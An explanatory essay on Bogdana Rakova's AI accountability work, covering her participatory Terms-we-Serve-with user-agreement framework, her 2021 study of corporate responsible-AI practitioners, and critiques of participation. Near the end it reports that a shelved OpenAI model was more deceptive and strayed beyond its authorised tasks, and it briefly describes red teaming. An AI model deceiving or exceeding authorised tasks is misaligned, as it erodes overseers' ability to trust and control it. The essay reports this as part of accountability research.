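# Bogdana Rakova's influence on AI accountability, and the critiques of participatory and contractual approaches

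## Take-it-or-leave-it contracts and the alternative Rakova proposed

Bogdana Rakova is a computer scientist who works on AI accountability, or how the organisations that build and run AI systems can answer to the people those systems affect. According to her profile at Data & Society, a research institute where she is an affiliate, she is a senior data scientist at the law firm DLA Piper, held a fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation from 2022 to 2024, and earlier worked at the consultancy Accenture and the non-profit Partnership on AI. Her two best-known contributions are a 2021 interview study of responsible-AI work inside companies and the Terms-we-Serve-with framework, which she developed with Renee Shelby of Google Research and Megan Ma of Stanford Law School. The framework's central idea is that the people an AI system affects should help write its user agreement.

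A user agreement is any document that governs the relation between a service and its users, such as a privacy policy or a set of community guidelines. The best known is the terms of service. It is a contract of adhesion, a standard contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or reject whole. Such contracts long predate the internet. Hoffman (2023), in *Defeating the Empire of Forms*, grants that modern commercial life is hard to imagine without them, even though most contract scholars believe that customers do not read them and that courts should not enforce many of their terms.

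### How agreement became a click

Contract law requires mutual assent, meaning that both sides agree to the terms. Mass-market software made that requirement harder to meet. When programs came in boxes, sellers put a licence inside and treated tearing the plastic as acceptance (a "shrinkwrap" agreement). Online, the customer clicked a button marked "I agree" ("clickwrap"). In the loosest form, "browsewrap" (sometimes spelled "browserwrap"), merely visiting a website counts as accepting its terms.

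American courts mostly accepted these contracts. In *Terms of Use* (2006), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley wrote that in the mid-1990s courts still wanted affirmative evidence of agreement, and none had enforced a shrinkwrap licence. By 2006, every court to consider clickwrap had enforced it, and most had enforced shrinkwrap too. But Lemley also found that courts had enforced browsewrap almost only against businesses, and that nearly all the decisions refusing to enforce it protected consumers. Even courts that upheld shrinkwrap and clickwrap contracts sometimes threw out particular clauses as unreasonable.

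*Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova, Shelby and Ma, 2023) relies on a later and gloomier paper by Lemley, *The Benefit of the Bargain*. In its abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Mark Lemley paper proposes presumption*, Lemley describes agreement to standard forms as "increasingly itself a fiction" and says courts are more willing than ever to defer to the forms' wording. Rakova and her co-authors adopt the word "fiction" and give their own reasons for it. An act such as a click counts as agreement, which reduces consent to a single yes or no. The user also cannot tell what she is giving up. In an ordinary sale, the buyer knows that she pays money and receives goods, whereas someone who signs up for an AI service knows what she gets, but the data she surrenders and the risks she takes on are unclear. She may also waive her claims against the company for damage when the system fails.

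Their other example is a university that makes its students sit exams under proctoring software. The students may fully understand the risks, but they have no choice and are not direct parties to the terms, so clearer wording or a better consent screen would not help them. The example strongly supports giving affected people a say, but it is also awkward for a remedy that works through contracts, because the people who most need protection are not parties to the contract.

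### Terms that one side can change

Companies also usually keep the right to change the terms after a user accepts them. In the blog post *Engaging on Responsible AI terms* (October 2023), Rakova gives the example of the video-call company Zoom. In March 2023, Zoom revised its online terms to allow it to process "Customer Content" for purposes including "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training", as quoted by the Mozilla Foundation (2023). Hardly anyone noticed until the website Stack Diary reported the change on Sunday 6 August, and an angry reaction followed. By Monday, Zoom had added a sentence promising not to train its models on customers' audio, video or chat without their consent, according to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023). David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law was not reassured, because the terms did not specify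 what would count as consent. "Sometimes consent could mean you agree to the Terms of Service," Brody told the reporter.

On 11 August Zoom went further and ruled out using such content to train its own or anyone else's AI models. In the same statement, Zoom (2023) said that customers who buy directly from the company, including large enterprises and those in regulated fields such as education and healthcare, have different contracts, which changes to the online terms do not affect. Zoom could therefore offer more stable terms, but did not offer them to the general public.

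The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that Zoom could go back on its assurances at any time by changing its terms of service (Schneier (2023), in *Zoom Can Spy on Your Calls and Use the Conversation*). He was writing about Zoom's earlier promise, but his point also applies to the firmer one.

The practice has carried over to AI services. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of six of them (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat) as they stood in November 2025. Two annotators coded each set of terms against 59 questions. Every provider could change its terms at any time, giving the consumer 30 days to accept or leave, and could change the service itself without notice. Every provider also made the user solely responsible for the system's outputs, although the user has no access to the underlying model.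 Rakova and her co-authors stress that companies can change terms without explicitly telling users. These six providers do promise notice of new terms, but the user can still only accept them or leave.

Users can still push back collectively, and in November 2026 they did so twice. Meta had planned commercial terms that would let it use content from the websites of businesses with accounts to train and improve its products. It postponed the change, removed the word "train", narrowed the permitted uses to advertising and business products, and then put the whole update on hold (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*). By then a Norwegian court had granted a temporary injunction and the British competition authority had announced an investigation. After sellers revolted against a new clause on AI training in its terms, the online marketplace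 Etsy said it would not use their content to train AI that can copy their work (Moon, 2026, *Etsy says it will not use sellers' content to train AI*).

The people subject to these terms therefore had some influence, but in all three disputes it came only after the company had written its text. In Zoom's case, it also depended on someone reading the terms five months late.

### From verification scripts to a new kind of contract

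Legal scholars have published hundreds of proposals to curb form contracts, according to Hoffman, but the contracts have kept spreading. Lemley proposes a presumption that a standard form cannot override the default rules of contract law unless the company offers customers a real choice between its terms and those defaults. Rakova instead wants people to help write the terms, an idea that comes more from computing than from law.

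Rakova's proposal draws on participatory AI, the practice of involving the people a system affects in its design, evaluation or governance. Researchers had already used participatory methods to write "model cards", short documents that describe what an AI model is for and how well it performs, which outsiders can use to hold developers accountable. Rakova and colleagues treat the user agreement as another accountability tool, one that companies have so far drafted without the people it binds.

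The proposal went through three versions. The earliest, by Rakova and Kahn (2019), in *Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreements Perspective*, dates from Rakova's time at Accenture, where Laura Kahn also worked. They found five faults in terms of service for AI systems:

- The terms do not adapt as people's preferences and identities change.
- They give users no channel for feedback, and the company has to fix them before anyone knows what the system will do. A person may learn that an algorithm discriminates only after it has done so.
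- They do not capture how particular data lead to particular outcomes.
- They leave a user who dislikes one change no option except to quit.
- They may vary by country but take little account of cities or smaller communities.

As a remedy, they proposed the Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreement, a set of scripts on an open-source platform. Each script checks whether an output of the AI system, such as a list of recommended videos, has some property. The developer and outside groups can write scripts, and users choose which ones to run. One script might track how much effort a user must spend before a recommender system registers that her tastes have changed, and alert her when that effort passes a threshold. A school board might write another to check that recommendations suit its pupils' ages.

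Rakova and Kahn said they did not intend the scheme to replace terms of service. They described it as a possible form of self-regulation, although they once refer to "legally binding" agreements, and they left prototypes and the question of how it would fit with existing law to future work. A script can alert a user to a problem, but the scheme does not oblige the company to act on it.

By 2022 Rakova was trying to change the contract itself. *Terms-we-Serve-with*, a short manifesto by Rakova, Ma and Shelby (2022), proposed a "social, computational, and legal contract" and illustrated it with an invented company, MetaForest, which uses drones and machine learning to restore ecosystems. MetaForest drafts its agreement in workshops with local communities and rewards them for taking part. The 2019 scripts reappear as a computable contract, meaning one whose terms software can check. It would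 run on each recommendation of a system that helps landowners sell carbon credits, to guard against unfair treatment of farmers in the Global South. Any later change to the agreement needs approval in workshops with the communities, policymakers and others concerned, the reverse of what Zoom did. But MetaForest is fictional and adopts the manifesto voluntarily, so the example cannot show why a real company would accept such limits.

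The list of principles kept changing. In Rakova's Mozilla Foundation blog post, *Terms-we-Serve-with*, complaint and mediation had already replaced verification and accountability, but veto power remained. In a workshop abstract with the same title, she had replaced the veto with "informed refusal". Rakova, Shelby and Ma settled the list in their 2023 article in *Big Data & Society*.

| 2022 manifesto | 2023 article |
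|---|---|
| **Co-constitution:** marginalised communities and other stakeholders help draft the agreement and receive a reward for it. | **Co-constitution:** affected communities help draft the agreement for pay, with priority for those who already face systemic inequality. |
| **Productive friction:** the parties bring conflicts into the open and talk them through. | **Addressing friction:** the parties look for disagreements and likely system failures, before and after launch. |
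| **Veto power:** people can stop a system, and the agreement states when the company must retire a model. | **Refusal:** people can decline or opt out, at any time and as a group. |
| **Verification:** open-source tools and computable contracts check that the company keeps to the terms. | **Complaint:** people report harm through open-source tools, to trusted third parties outside the company. |
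| **Accountability:** mediation, with apology at its centre, takes the place of a court case. | **Disclosure-centred mediation:** the company discloses the harm, takes responsibility and apologises before an impartial mediator. |

Two of these changes are substantive. A veto stops a system for everyone, whereas someone who refuses may only be keeping herself out of it. Verification tests the company's conduct directly, output by output, while complaints depend on someone noticing harm and reporting it. The later version probably catches more kinds of harm, since a script can't easily detect that an answer is demeaning, but it puts more of the burden on the people harmed.

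Algorithmic reparation, an idea from the sociologist Jenny Davis and colleagues, connects the items on the 2023 list. It means designing and governing algorithmic systems so that someone names and repairs the harm they do, above all to groups already at a disadvantage. A "reparative" user agreement contains mechanisms that allow and encourage such repair. Rakova and Kahn had left terms of service in place, but the 2023 article ends with a call for a "radical restructuring" of the take-it-or-leave-it contract.

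Rakova's practical advice is milder. In her October 2023 post, she suggests clauses a company could add to its existing terms. One would let users negotiate through a third-party tool, and another would send reports of harm to an independent forum. A company could adopt both and still write the rest of the document alone.

### Why work through contracts at all

The argument for using contracts is that a user agreement can be specific to one product and the people around it, whereas a law has to cover the general public and a wide range of uses. The Mozilla post points out that Australia's AI ethics framework treats contestability, the ability to challenge an algorithm's decision, as a core principle, as did a proposed European directive on AI liability. Unlike a principle, an agreement can tell a particular user where to send a complaint and who will read it. Rakova and colleagues add that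 legislation tends to focus on data rather than on what algorithms do with it. User agreements likewise have much about privacy but little about systems that reproduce demeaning stereotypes or distribute loans and jobs unfairly.

They do not offer contracts as a substitute for law, and they say policymakers can help by recognising such agreements in the rules that govern contracts. But the company has to take the first step by letting other people into the drafting. Rakova reports that AI builders often begin by asking how to get a company to change. She answers that individuals and communities should act locally within a larger theory of change, and that a company that adopts the framework will be better prepared for coming regulation.

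Schneier drew the opposite lesson from the Zoom affair, arguing that people should not have to rely on the goodwill of profit-making firms to protect their rights, and therefore need regulation. Rakova wants regulation too, but Schneier's argument exposes the weakest point of the contractual approach. An agreement that a community helped to write protects people no better than Zoom's promise if the company can later rewrite it alone. The 2022 manifesto addressed this by requiring the community's approval for every change. The five dimensions of 2023 rely instead on continuing consent and refusal, which lets people object to a new text but does not clearly let them block it.

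## The study of responsible-AI work in companies, and who has built on Rakova's research

A company that makes promises about its AI systems also needs employees who can hold it to them. In responsible-AI work, employees try to find, prevent or correct harm from their own organisation's AI systems. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Jingying Yang, Henriette Cramer and Rumman Chowdhury asked people who do this work what helped them and what got in their way. The four came from Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI.

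In late 2019, Rakova and her colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. Most of the organisations were large companies that build or use AI. The researchers found participants by snowball sampling, in which each interviewee may suggest others. They then ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups took a scenario based on common industry practice and looked for obstacles and ways around them.

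Fourteen of the 26 interviewees did their responsible-AI work alone, and 11 volunteered their time. Rakova (2021) adds in *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity*, a summary for the Partnership on AI, that some described stress from the work. Several had left their organisations by December 2020, when the study was accepted for publication. A company that relies on one volunteer can lose its responsible-AI work when that person leaves.

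### Four questions about how a company works

The researchers grouped what interviewees told them under four questions. For each, they described the prevalent practice, an emerging practice that some interviewees had begun to see, and the practice interviewees hoped for.

| Question | Prevalent | Emerging | Aspirational |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When and how do we act?** | The company reacts to outside pressure, such as bad press. | Some staff raise problems before the public notices them. | Staff throughout the company have the means to anticipate risks. |
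| **How do we measure success?** | Managers trade responsibility off against product performance, often on poor information. | The company sets up measures and processes to evaluate responsible-AI work. | The company counts effects on society among its results. |
| **Which internal structures do we rely on?** | Nobody clearly owns the work, so it falls through the cracks. | The company adds support, such as a review board, to the structures it has. | Every product team carries responsibility as part of its normal process. |
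| **How do we resolve tensions?** | The incentives of individuals, teams and the company conflict. | The company imposes rigid incentives, which discourage people from raising ethical problems. | The company settles conflicts by its stated mission and values. |

The first row matters most for people outside the company, because if a company acts out of fear of bad publicity, it has little reason to address a harm that no journalist has noticed. The interviewees' accounts also explain why good intentions inside a product team may not help. Teams release an early version quickly and are then judged on growth or revenue, while harm to a small group of users may take longer to appear and may never affect those figures.

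In the table's last row, the emerging practice is arguably no better than the prevalent one, since a company that tries to fix muddled incentives with rigid ones can discourage people from doing the work at all. Rakova warns that not every emerging practice will lead to the future the interviewees wanted.

Rakova and her co-authors point out that legal compliance, privacy and diversity work went through a similar sequence, in which organisations published principles, created special roles and then struggled to get results. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), adds an example from the 1990s, when researchers examined the ethics programmes of America's 1,000 largest companies. Most of the companies had adopted inexpensive measures such as a written code, but they varied widely in whether they put the code into practice.

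### A veto that nobody can overrule

The best-known recommendation came from the workshop, where several groups said that before asking how to make an AI system fair, a company should ask whether the system is appropriate at all, and that someone should be able to answer no. They wanted individual employees to have this veto through whistleblower protections, and internal oversight committees, board members and outside investors to have it too. Rakova describes the most important design feature as respect for the decision to stop, which no other consideration may overrule.

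This is a much stronger demand than anything in the table. Managers can weigh a review board's advice against revenue and launch anyway, but they could not launch over a veto. The proposal also groups powers that are very different in practice. A board of directors can order a company to stop, while whistleblower protection only lets an employee report a system without losing her job. A veto that nobody can overrule would also protect mistaken decisions, including decisions to block systems that would have helped people, and Rakova does not explain in the summary how a company would guard against that.

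The groups made three other recommendations:

- **Combine internal and external pressure.** Employees have better access to information, while outside groups can build coalitions and may be able to speak more freely, because they need not fear for their jobs.
- **Open channels for communication.** One group suggested regular town halls where employees could comment on the organisation's values.
- **Plan the order of the changes.** The measures depend on one another. Employees will not speak candidly at a town hall, for example, until they have protection against retaliation.

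Participants in a conference exercise proposed all four. They had not tried them in a company, and Rakova offers the proposals as a starting point for experiments.

Rakova also concluded that people outside these companies should support those inside. The summary appeared in March 2021, shortly after Google fired Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its Ethical AI team, amid continuing controversy over the departure of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Employees are a weak safeguard on their own if they can lose their jobs for unwelcome findings. The 2022 Terms-we-Serve-with manifesto would give people outside the company a veto as well.

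### How far 26 interviews can reach

Interviews like these are useful for learning how something goes wrong. An interviewee can explain that her manager approved of her fairness review but gave her no time for it, which a questionnaire would probably miss. When people in 19 organisations describe similar obstacles, those obstacles are unlikely to be specific to one employer.

The interviews cannot show how common the obstacles are across the industry. Fourteen of 26 people is just over half of this sample, so "prevalent" describes only the people the researchers reached. Snowball sampling makes the problem worse, because people tend to recommend colleagues who share their experiences and perhaps their frustrations.

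The study's evidence about causes is also limited because all the interviewees worked on responsible-AI projects. The executives who turned down their requests might have given different reasons. The researchers recorded only 11 of the interviews, so much of the analysis depends on notes they took at the time.

*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) raises a related objection to the many studies that draw their participants from Big Tech companies or universities, and lists the interview study, then a preprint, among them. A company with three engineers has no responsible-AI team to integrate into its product teams, and much of the table would have little relevance to it. The interviews also predate ChatGPT by three years, so they do not cover how companies manage general-purpose chatbots.

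The recommendations are even weaker as evidence, because the study did not compare companies that had a veto or a review board with companies that did not. The table records what practitioners believe would help, but not whether it would reduce harm to users.

### What later researchers have added

The finding that has held up best is that companies leave responsible-AI work to individuals without giving them power. The strongest support comes from *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a separate qualitative study of AI ethics workers in technology companies. It describes companies whose policies, practices and outcomes do not match. The workers have to rely on personal influence because they have no formal authority, and their work competes for attention with product launches and the metrics attached to them. Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships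 their influence depends on.

Ali and colleagues also report that workers who press for ethical changes do so at personal risk, which may be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds. The number of volunteers in the 2021 study only hints at this. Because Ali and colleagues gathered new evidence, their agreement with that study supports it more strongly than a citation would.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, extend the research to China and to a newer kind of work, red teaming, in which people deliberately attack an AI system to find its failures before others do. They interviewed 17 people involved in it. Eleven said that red teaming began only after the software had been built, even though searching for problems before the public finds them looks like progress by the standards of the 2021 table. Four described it as coming just before release, when any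 serious finding meant expensive rework.

One of them had worked on a weather-prediction system. The red team found a way to get in through a back door and pause the sensors linked to the AI. The leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said the company aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, which was enough to avoid the regulator's attention.

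The 2021 scheme doesn't account for cases like these, since a company can move from reacting to problems to anticipating them and still refuse to act on what it finds. The workshop groups had wanted a power to stop the system, but in the weather case leaders used their power to stop the test. The sample is again small, though, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Several were university researchers rather than company employees.

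Ren and colleagues cite the 2021 study several times, mostly as background. They overstate it once, crediting it for the claim that outside groups "are often more free to speak up" than internal ones. In Rakova's summary, workshop participants suggested that outside groups "may be able" to apply pressure more freely, which is plausible but was not tested in the workshop.

Ruster's review also relies on the study without testing it. Ruster identifies four barriers to responsible AI and uses the interviews as evidence for two of them, employees' lack of power to act and organisational culture. For the first, Ruster also cites later research by David Widder and colleagues, who found that software engineers were able and willing to spot ethical problems but often could not get them fixed. Some kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their income, feared blacklisting or needed the job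 for a visa. A better checklist would not help these engineers. Ruster argues more broadly that the barriers arise at every level, from a company's purpose down to its code, while technical toolkits address only processes and parameters.

Microsoft researchers have gone furthest in turning observations of this kind into a management tool. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) describes 24 dimensions, such as leadership, timing and accountability, each with five levels from "latent" to "leading". The team drew up the dimensions from 47 interviews, then revised them and wrote the levels with the help of 56 experts inside Microsoft. Some people joined both stages, so 90 people took part in total. A later version, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), keeps the same 24 dimensions in the same three groups.

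The model clearly resembles the 2021 table, but the resemblance is weak evidence that it was based on the table. Vorvoreanu and colleagues list the interview study among "Related Papers" in an appendix, and their introduction cites a different article that Rakova co-wrote to explain how hard it is to put principles into practice. The model is better described as a parallel, much more detailed effort. It supports the workshop's view that reforms depend on one another, since the Microsoft team also found that progress on one dimension often requires progress on others. The team warns that excellent tools do not have the same effect as excellent leadership and culture, and advises against averaging the scores.

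The Microsoft model draws on 90 participants, compared with 26 interviews in the 2021 study, but they came largely from one company instead of 19. It also shares the earlier study's main weakness. Experts decided what maturity looks like, and the team had not yet piloted the model in 2023, so there was no evidence that a company at level five harms fewer people than one at level two. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) gives better estimates of how common different practices are because it surveyed 1,000 organisations, although it relies on companies to describe themselves accurately.

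### The smaller following of the Terms-we-Serve-with framework

Rakova's other main contribution, the Terms-we-Serve-with framework, has had less attention. As of April 2026, Crossref, a registry in which publishers record citations, listed 11 works citing the 2023 article on it. Citation counts are a poor measure of quality, and a proposal that crosses law, computing and sociology may have no natural audience in any of them. Still, nobody appears to have published a critique of the framework, which suggests that few scholars have engaged with it closely. The main practical trial, a workshop in South Africa, involved Rakova directly.

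Rakova has continued one part of the framework in an initiative called Speculative Friction. The framework treats some friction, meaning anything that slows a user down, as useful because a pause or a disagreement can reveal a problem before it does harm. Software designers usually treat friction as a fault to remove. The initiative applies the framework's idea to generative AI through speculative design, which means imagining hypothetical products to raise questions about existing ones. This method generates ideas but does not test whether companies would accept the friction or whether users would benefit from it.

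Both works have also reached people outside universities. In 2020 Rakova and her three co-authors on the interview study wrote an article for managers, *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, in *MIT Sloan Management Review*, and the Mozilla Foundation has published her posts on user agreements. But no government or standards body appears to have based a rule on either work, even where official documents use similar wording. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), organisations should determine whether the development or deployment of a system should proceed. That is close to the question the workshop groups wanted companies to ask first, but it is also a common step in managing any risky project, so the overlap is not evidence that the institute took it from Rakova.

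### Two decisions at OpenAI

Two events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 are a rough check on whether the 2021 findings still describe a leading AI company. There is no sign that Rakova's work influenced either event.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

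The interviewees of 2019 mostly described companies that acted after a public embarrassment. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, which is closer to what they hoped for. This may not have been a veto in the workshop's sense. A veto is tested when safety staff refuse a release that executives want, and the reports describe no such conflict. The workshop groups also had in mind a decision to stop development, whereas OpenAI held back one model and released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

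The second event was OpenAI's announcement on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement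 about safety.

If the researchers are right, the case is a severe example of the personal risk that Ali and colleagues describe; if OpenAI is right, it enforced a confidentiality rule like those at most companies. Either way, the dispute shows a difficulty with the workshop's advice to combine insiders' knowledge with outsiders' freedom, because whoever passes information between them is usually bound by the company's rules.

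## Writing the terms with communities, and the limits of scale and power

The Terms-we-Serve-with framework involves outsiders earlier, while a company is still writing its user agreement. Two of its five dimensions, co-constitution and addressing friction, cover the drafting. Rakova and colleagues present both as principles rather than instructions, but their 2023 article gives enough detail to infer a rough procedure.

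### From choosing the drafters to a finished agreement

The company starts with the product, because a lending system and a system for reporting violence affect different people. With help from experts in the field, it works out which groups the system will affect and puts the most disadvantaged first. Members of a community may share a place, an interest or an experience of discrimination. Neither the article nor the 2022 manifesto suggests how much the company should pay community members.

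The drafters then decide which uses of the system they want and what should happen when it harms someone or doesn't work. At this stage they look for friction, which includes conflicts between the parties and the problems that arise when a system fails its users, some of whom its designers never had in mind. They can find clues in people's "folk theories", the explanations people invent for how an algorithm treats them. The drafters can also add friction on purpose, such as a warning before a user shares her data.

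The procedure gives much less detail on how to settle a disagreement. Farmers might want a carbon-credit estimation system to err in their favour, for example, while the brokers who sell the credits want the opposite. The article proposes mediation for harm that has already happened, but no voting rule or final decision-maker for the drafting. Since the company also picks the drafters, it may well make the final decision.

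The result should be a user agreement for one product in one setting. It documents the permitted uses, the terms for refusal, complaint and mediation, and what the developers will do at each stage of the system's life.

Rakova and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by the legal scholar Zev Eigen as evidence that ordinary people would engage with a contract if they could change it. By their account, people who knew the relevant conditions and could change even one term became actively engaged and negotiated for that term before consenting. Large platforms do not promise even this much choice. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that no platform in its sample commits to letting users consent separately to different uses of their data.

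Eigen's result is good evidence for letting each user choose a term or two, but weaker evidence for community drafting, where people must work through a whole document, agree with one another and speak for others who are absent. A company could also exploit the effect by offering one negotiable term so that users feel they chose the rest.

### The Kwanele workshop

The framework has had one documented trial, with Kwanele – Bringing Women Justice, a South African organisation that helps women and children report gender-based violence and get the crimes prosecuted. Kwanele was using a large language model to build a chatbot that would explain the law, guide people through reporting and talk with victims in distress. It wanted the chatbot to fit its mission and its users' needs.

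Rakova and colleagues recruited 15 experts in AI transparency and accountability through a Mozilla working group, including members of Kwanele's team, academics, policymakers and people from civil society. They met online and split for an hour into five groups, one for each dimension. They used design fiction, in which people imagine a future product to think through its consequences.

Mozilla Foundation's *Designing critical feminist interventions* describes the discussions group by group. The friction group imagined self-care reminders and warnings about who would receive a user's data. The complaint group noted that users could feel alienated when a chatbot fails to understand them, and that the support staff who hear from users often have no proper way to reach the product team. Another group, still under the manifesto's heading of "veto power", discussed bias in language models and what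 data to share with the police.

From the notes, the researchers drew five themes for a user agreement:

- Scenarios that explain the terms in context should replace a single yes-or-no choice.
- People need clear routes for escalating harm caused by the AI, suited to different communities.
- Staff should confirm, recognise and acknowledge each complaint, then follow it up.
- The interface should be compassionate and open about how it works.
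- Product teams should hear more from the frontline workers who process reports.

These are sensible ideas, and some are specific enough for a company to adopt. But the workshop did not test co-constitution as the framework defines it. The article does not report recruiting survivors as a group, although according to the Mozilla Foundation post, the sensitivity of the subject is an even stronger reason to centre the likely users. The participants produced material for an agreement, but the article does not report a finished one. It says only that Kwanele had "taken steps towards a practical implementation".

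Conditions were also unusually favourable. Kwanele wanted to take part, and its mission was to help the same people the framework is meant to protect. Mozilla backed it as a winner of the foundation's Responsible AI Challenge, according to Mozilla's *Making trustworthy chatbots to support women plagued by violence and abuse*. The trial is therefore little guide to how the framework would work with a company that expects to lose money or control by sharing the drafting.

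Before the workshop began, Kwanele had also decided to build a chatbot. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops on media coverage of gender-related violence that left open whether to build an AI tool. Participants had many ideas for AI tools but worried about false information and the "homogenization of stories". One hoped that the process would teach people to examine news coverage so well that the AI system "may ultimately be unnecessary". Participants can't easily reach that conclusion in a workshop that starts with the product already chosen.

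### From Kwanele to GRIT

By November 2024, Kwanele had become Gender Rights in Tech, or GRIT, according to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Gender justice for all* (2024). Its founder, Leonora Tima, started the project after a 19-year-old relative was killed in 2020.

GRIT later consulted far more people than the workshop had. The BBC's *I built this 'AI aunt' for women after family tragedy* reported in November 2025 that Tima and her team asked more than 800 people how they used their phones to talk about violence and what stopped them from seeking help. People told the team they wanted the chatbot, Zuzi, to be like an aunt. One of the key workshops on Zuzi was with sex workers, according to Gender Links' *Chat box assists sex workers to access safe abortion*.

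All this is participation in designing a product. The BBC report does not mention the Terms-we-Serve-with framework or say who wrote the app's terms of service, so it is no evidence that those terms include any of the five dimensions. Some features do resemble ideas from the workshop. When a user presses the help button, the app records 20 seconds of audio and alerts a private response centre, where a trained operator calls her. But the button is for reporting violence by another person, whereas workshop participants wanted a way to report harm caused by the AI.

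GRIT reported that the app had 13,000 users and received about 10,000 requests for help in September 2025. Those figures predate Zuzi, which was due to launch that November and which GRIT now lists as part of the app. Even newer figures would not test the framework. They would show that many people need help, which could be true whether or not GRIT wrote the terms alone.

A better test would be what happens when Zuzi makes a mistake. Lisa Vetten, a South African specialist in gender-based violence, told the BBC that she worries when chatbots give women "very confident answers to their legal problems". A woman who acts on a wrong answer needs to know where to report it and who will respond. If GRIT's terms included this information, the workshop would have had a practical result.

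### Unpaid work and borrowed legitimacy

Critics of participatory AI worry about participation-washing, in which an organisation presents weak or extractive consultation as real participation. Much of their criticism applies to Rakova's framework, although it concerns participation in general.

In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) point out that millions of people already take part in machine learning, mostly without pay or any say in the result, by labeling images and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Sloane and her co-authors want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who agree. They also expect companies to consult people less as a product grows. A company may pay for workshops early on, but later it expects to enter new markets without paying for more.

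In *Power to the People*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) are more concerned with who benefits. They describe a project in which over 400 volunteers built machine-translation benchmarks for 39 African languages. Companies could use the results to improve their own products and give the speakers nothing in return. By contrast, Māori speakers in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, kept the data from companies and insisted that any technology built with it benefit Māori first. Birhane and colleagues add that an invitation to participate always leaves someone out, typically the people who are worst off or have no time to attend.

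Rakova and colleagues acknowledge that participation is no panacea and can become exploitative. In response, they propose paying participants, giving priority to disadvantaged groups and continuing engagement after launch. In the 2022 manifesto, the fictional company MetaForest also adopts a Māori data licence under which any benefits from a community's data return to that community.

Paying the drafters is fair, but it doesn't help the far larger number of people whose data and clicks improve the system. The licence is more promising because it gives a community control of something the company needs. Most chatbot users have no such asset, and the company can replace any of them, so they would have much less leverage in drafting the terms than the Māori speakers had.

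### The participatory ceiling

Foundation models, general-purpose models on which many products are built, make the problem harder. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how developers had involved the public in such models and found that most efforts went no further than consultation or limited discussion.

In one of the more ambitious cases, Anthropic asked a representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a model. The model's developers kept the principles with high agreement and dropped the more controversial ones. Participants could not tell how much their votes had changed the model, and they had no say in its training data or uses.

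Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant for nearly every use. One reason is that the companies that own the models have little incentive to share control. The other is that people know most about their own circumstances, while the model has to work everywhere. A teacher can judge the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom much better than whether a model should value respect above clarity. Public ownership would remove only the first problem, because a central body would still be building one model for everyone.

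Kwanele's agreement could oblige it to correct Zuzi's errors or connect a user to a social worker, but it could not make the supplier of the underlying language model retrain the model. Rakova and her co-authors leave the question of how their framework applies to large language models to future research.

As an alternative, Suresh and colleagues propose two layers above the foundation model. In the "subfloor", organisations from one field, such as healthcare, develop shared data, audits and rules. The "surface" is a particular product in a particular place. They imagine a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups pool recordings of different dialects and accents, use them to improve a shared speech model, and name the risks that auditors should check. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use the tool at all, without having to repeat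 the audits.

This division of labour is plausible, but the case is hypothetical. The division also depends on the foundation model's developer responding to demands from the layers above, which again raises the question of whether the developer has an incentive to do so.

*The Right to AI* (2025) argues that communities should have both access to AI systems and the power to influence them, partly because companies train models on data the public produced. This is a good reason to want to overcome the limits on participation. But even if communities had a right to shape a universal model, its developer would still have to decide what to do when they wanted incompatible things.

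### An illustration: 200 workshops

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's model is used in 200 settings, such as schools, clinics and banks, and that each holds one workshop of 15 people, the size of Kwanele's. In Rakova and colleagues' MetaForest example, every change to the agreement needs approval in new workshops. If the company changes its terms four times in a year, it needs five rounds of workshops, one for the original terms and one for each change.

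| Who drafts | Workshops per round | Places per round | Places over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 200 settings | 200 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Ten sectors of 20 settings each | 10 | 150 | 750 |
| Ten sectors, plus 20 settings with special needs | 30 | 450 | 2,250 |

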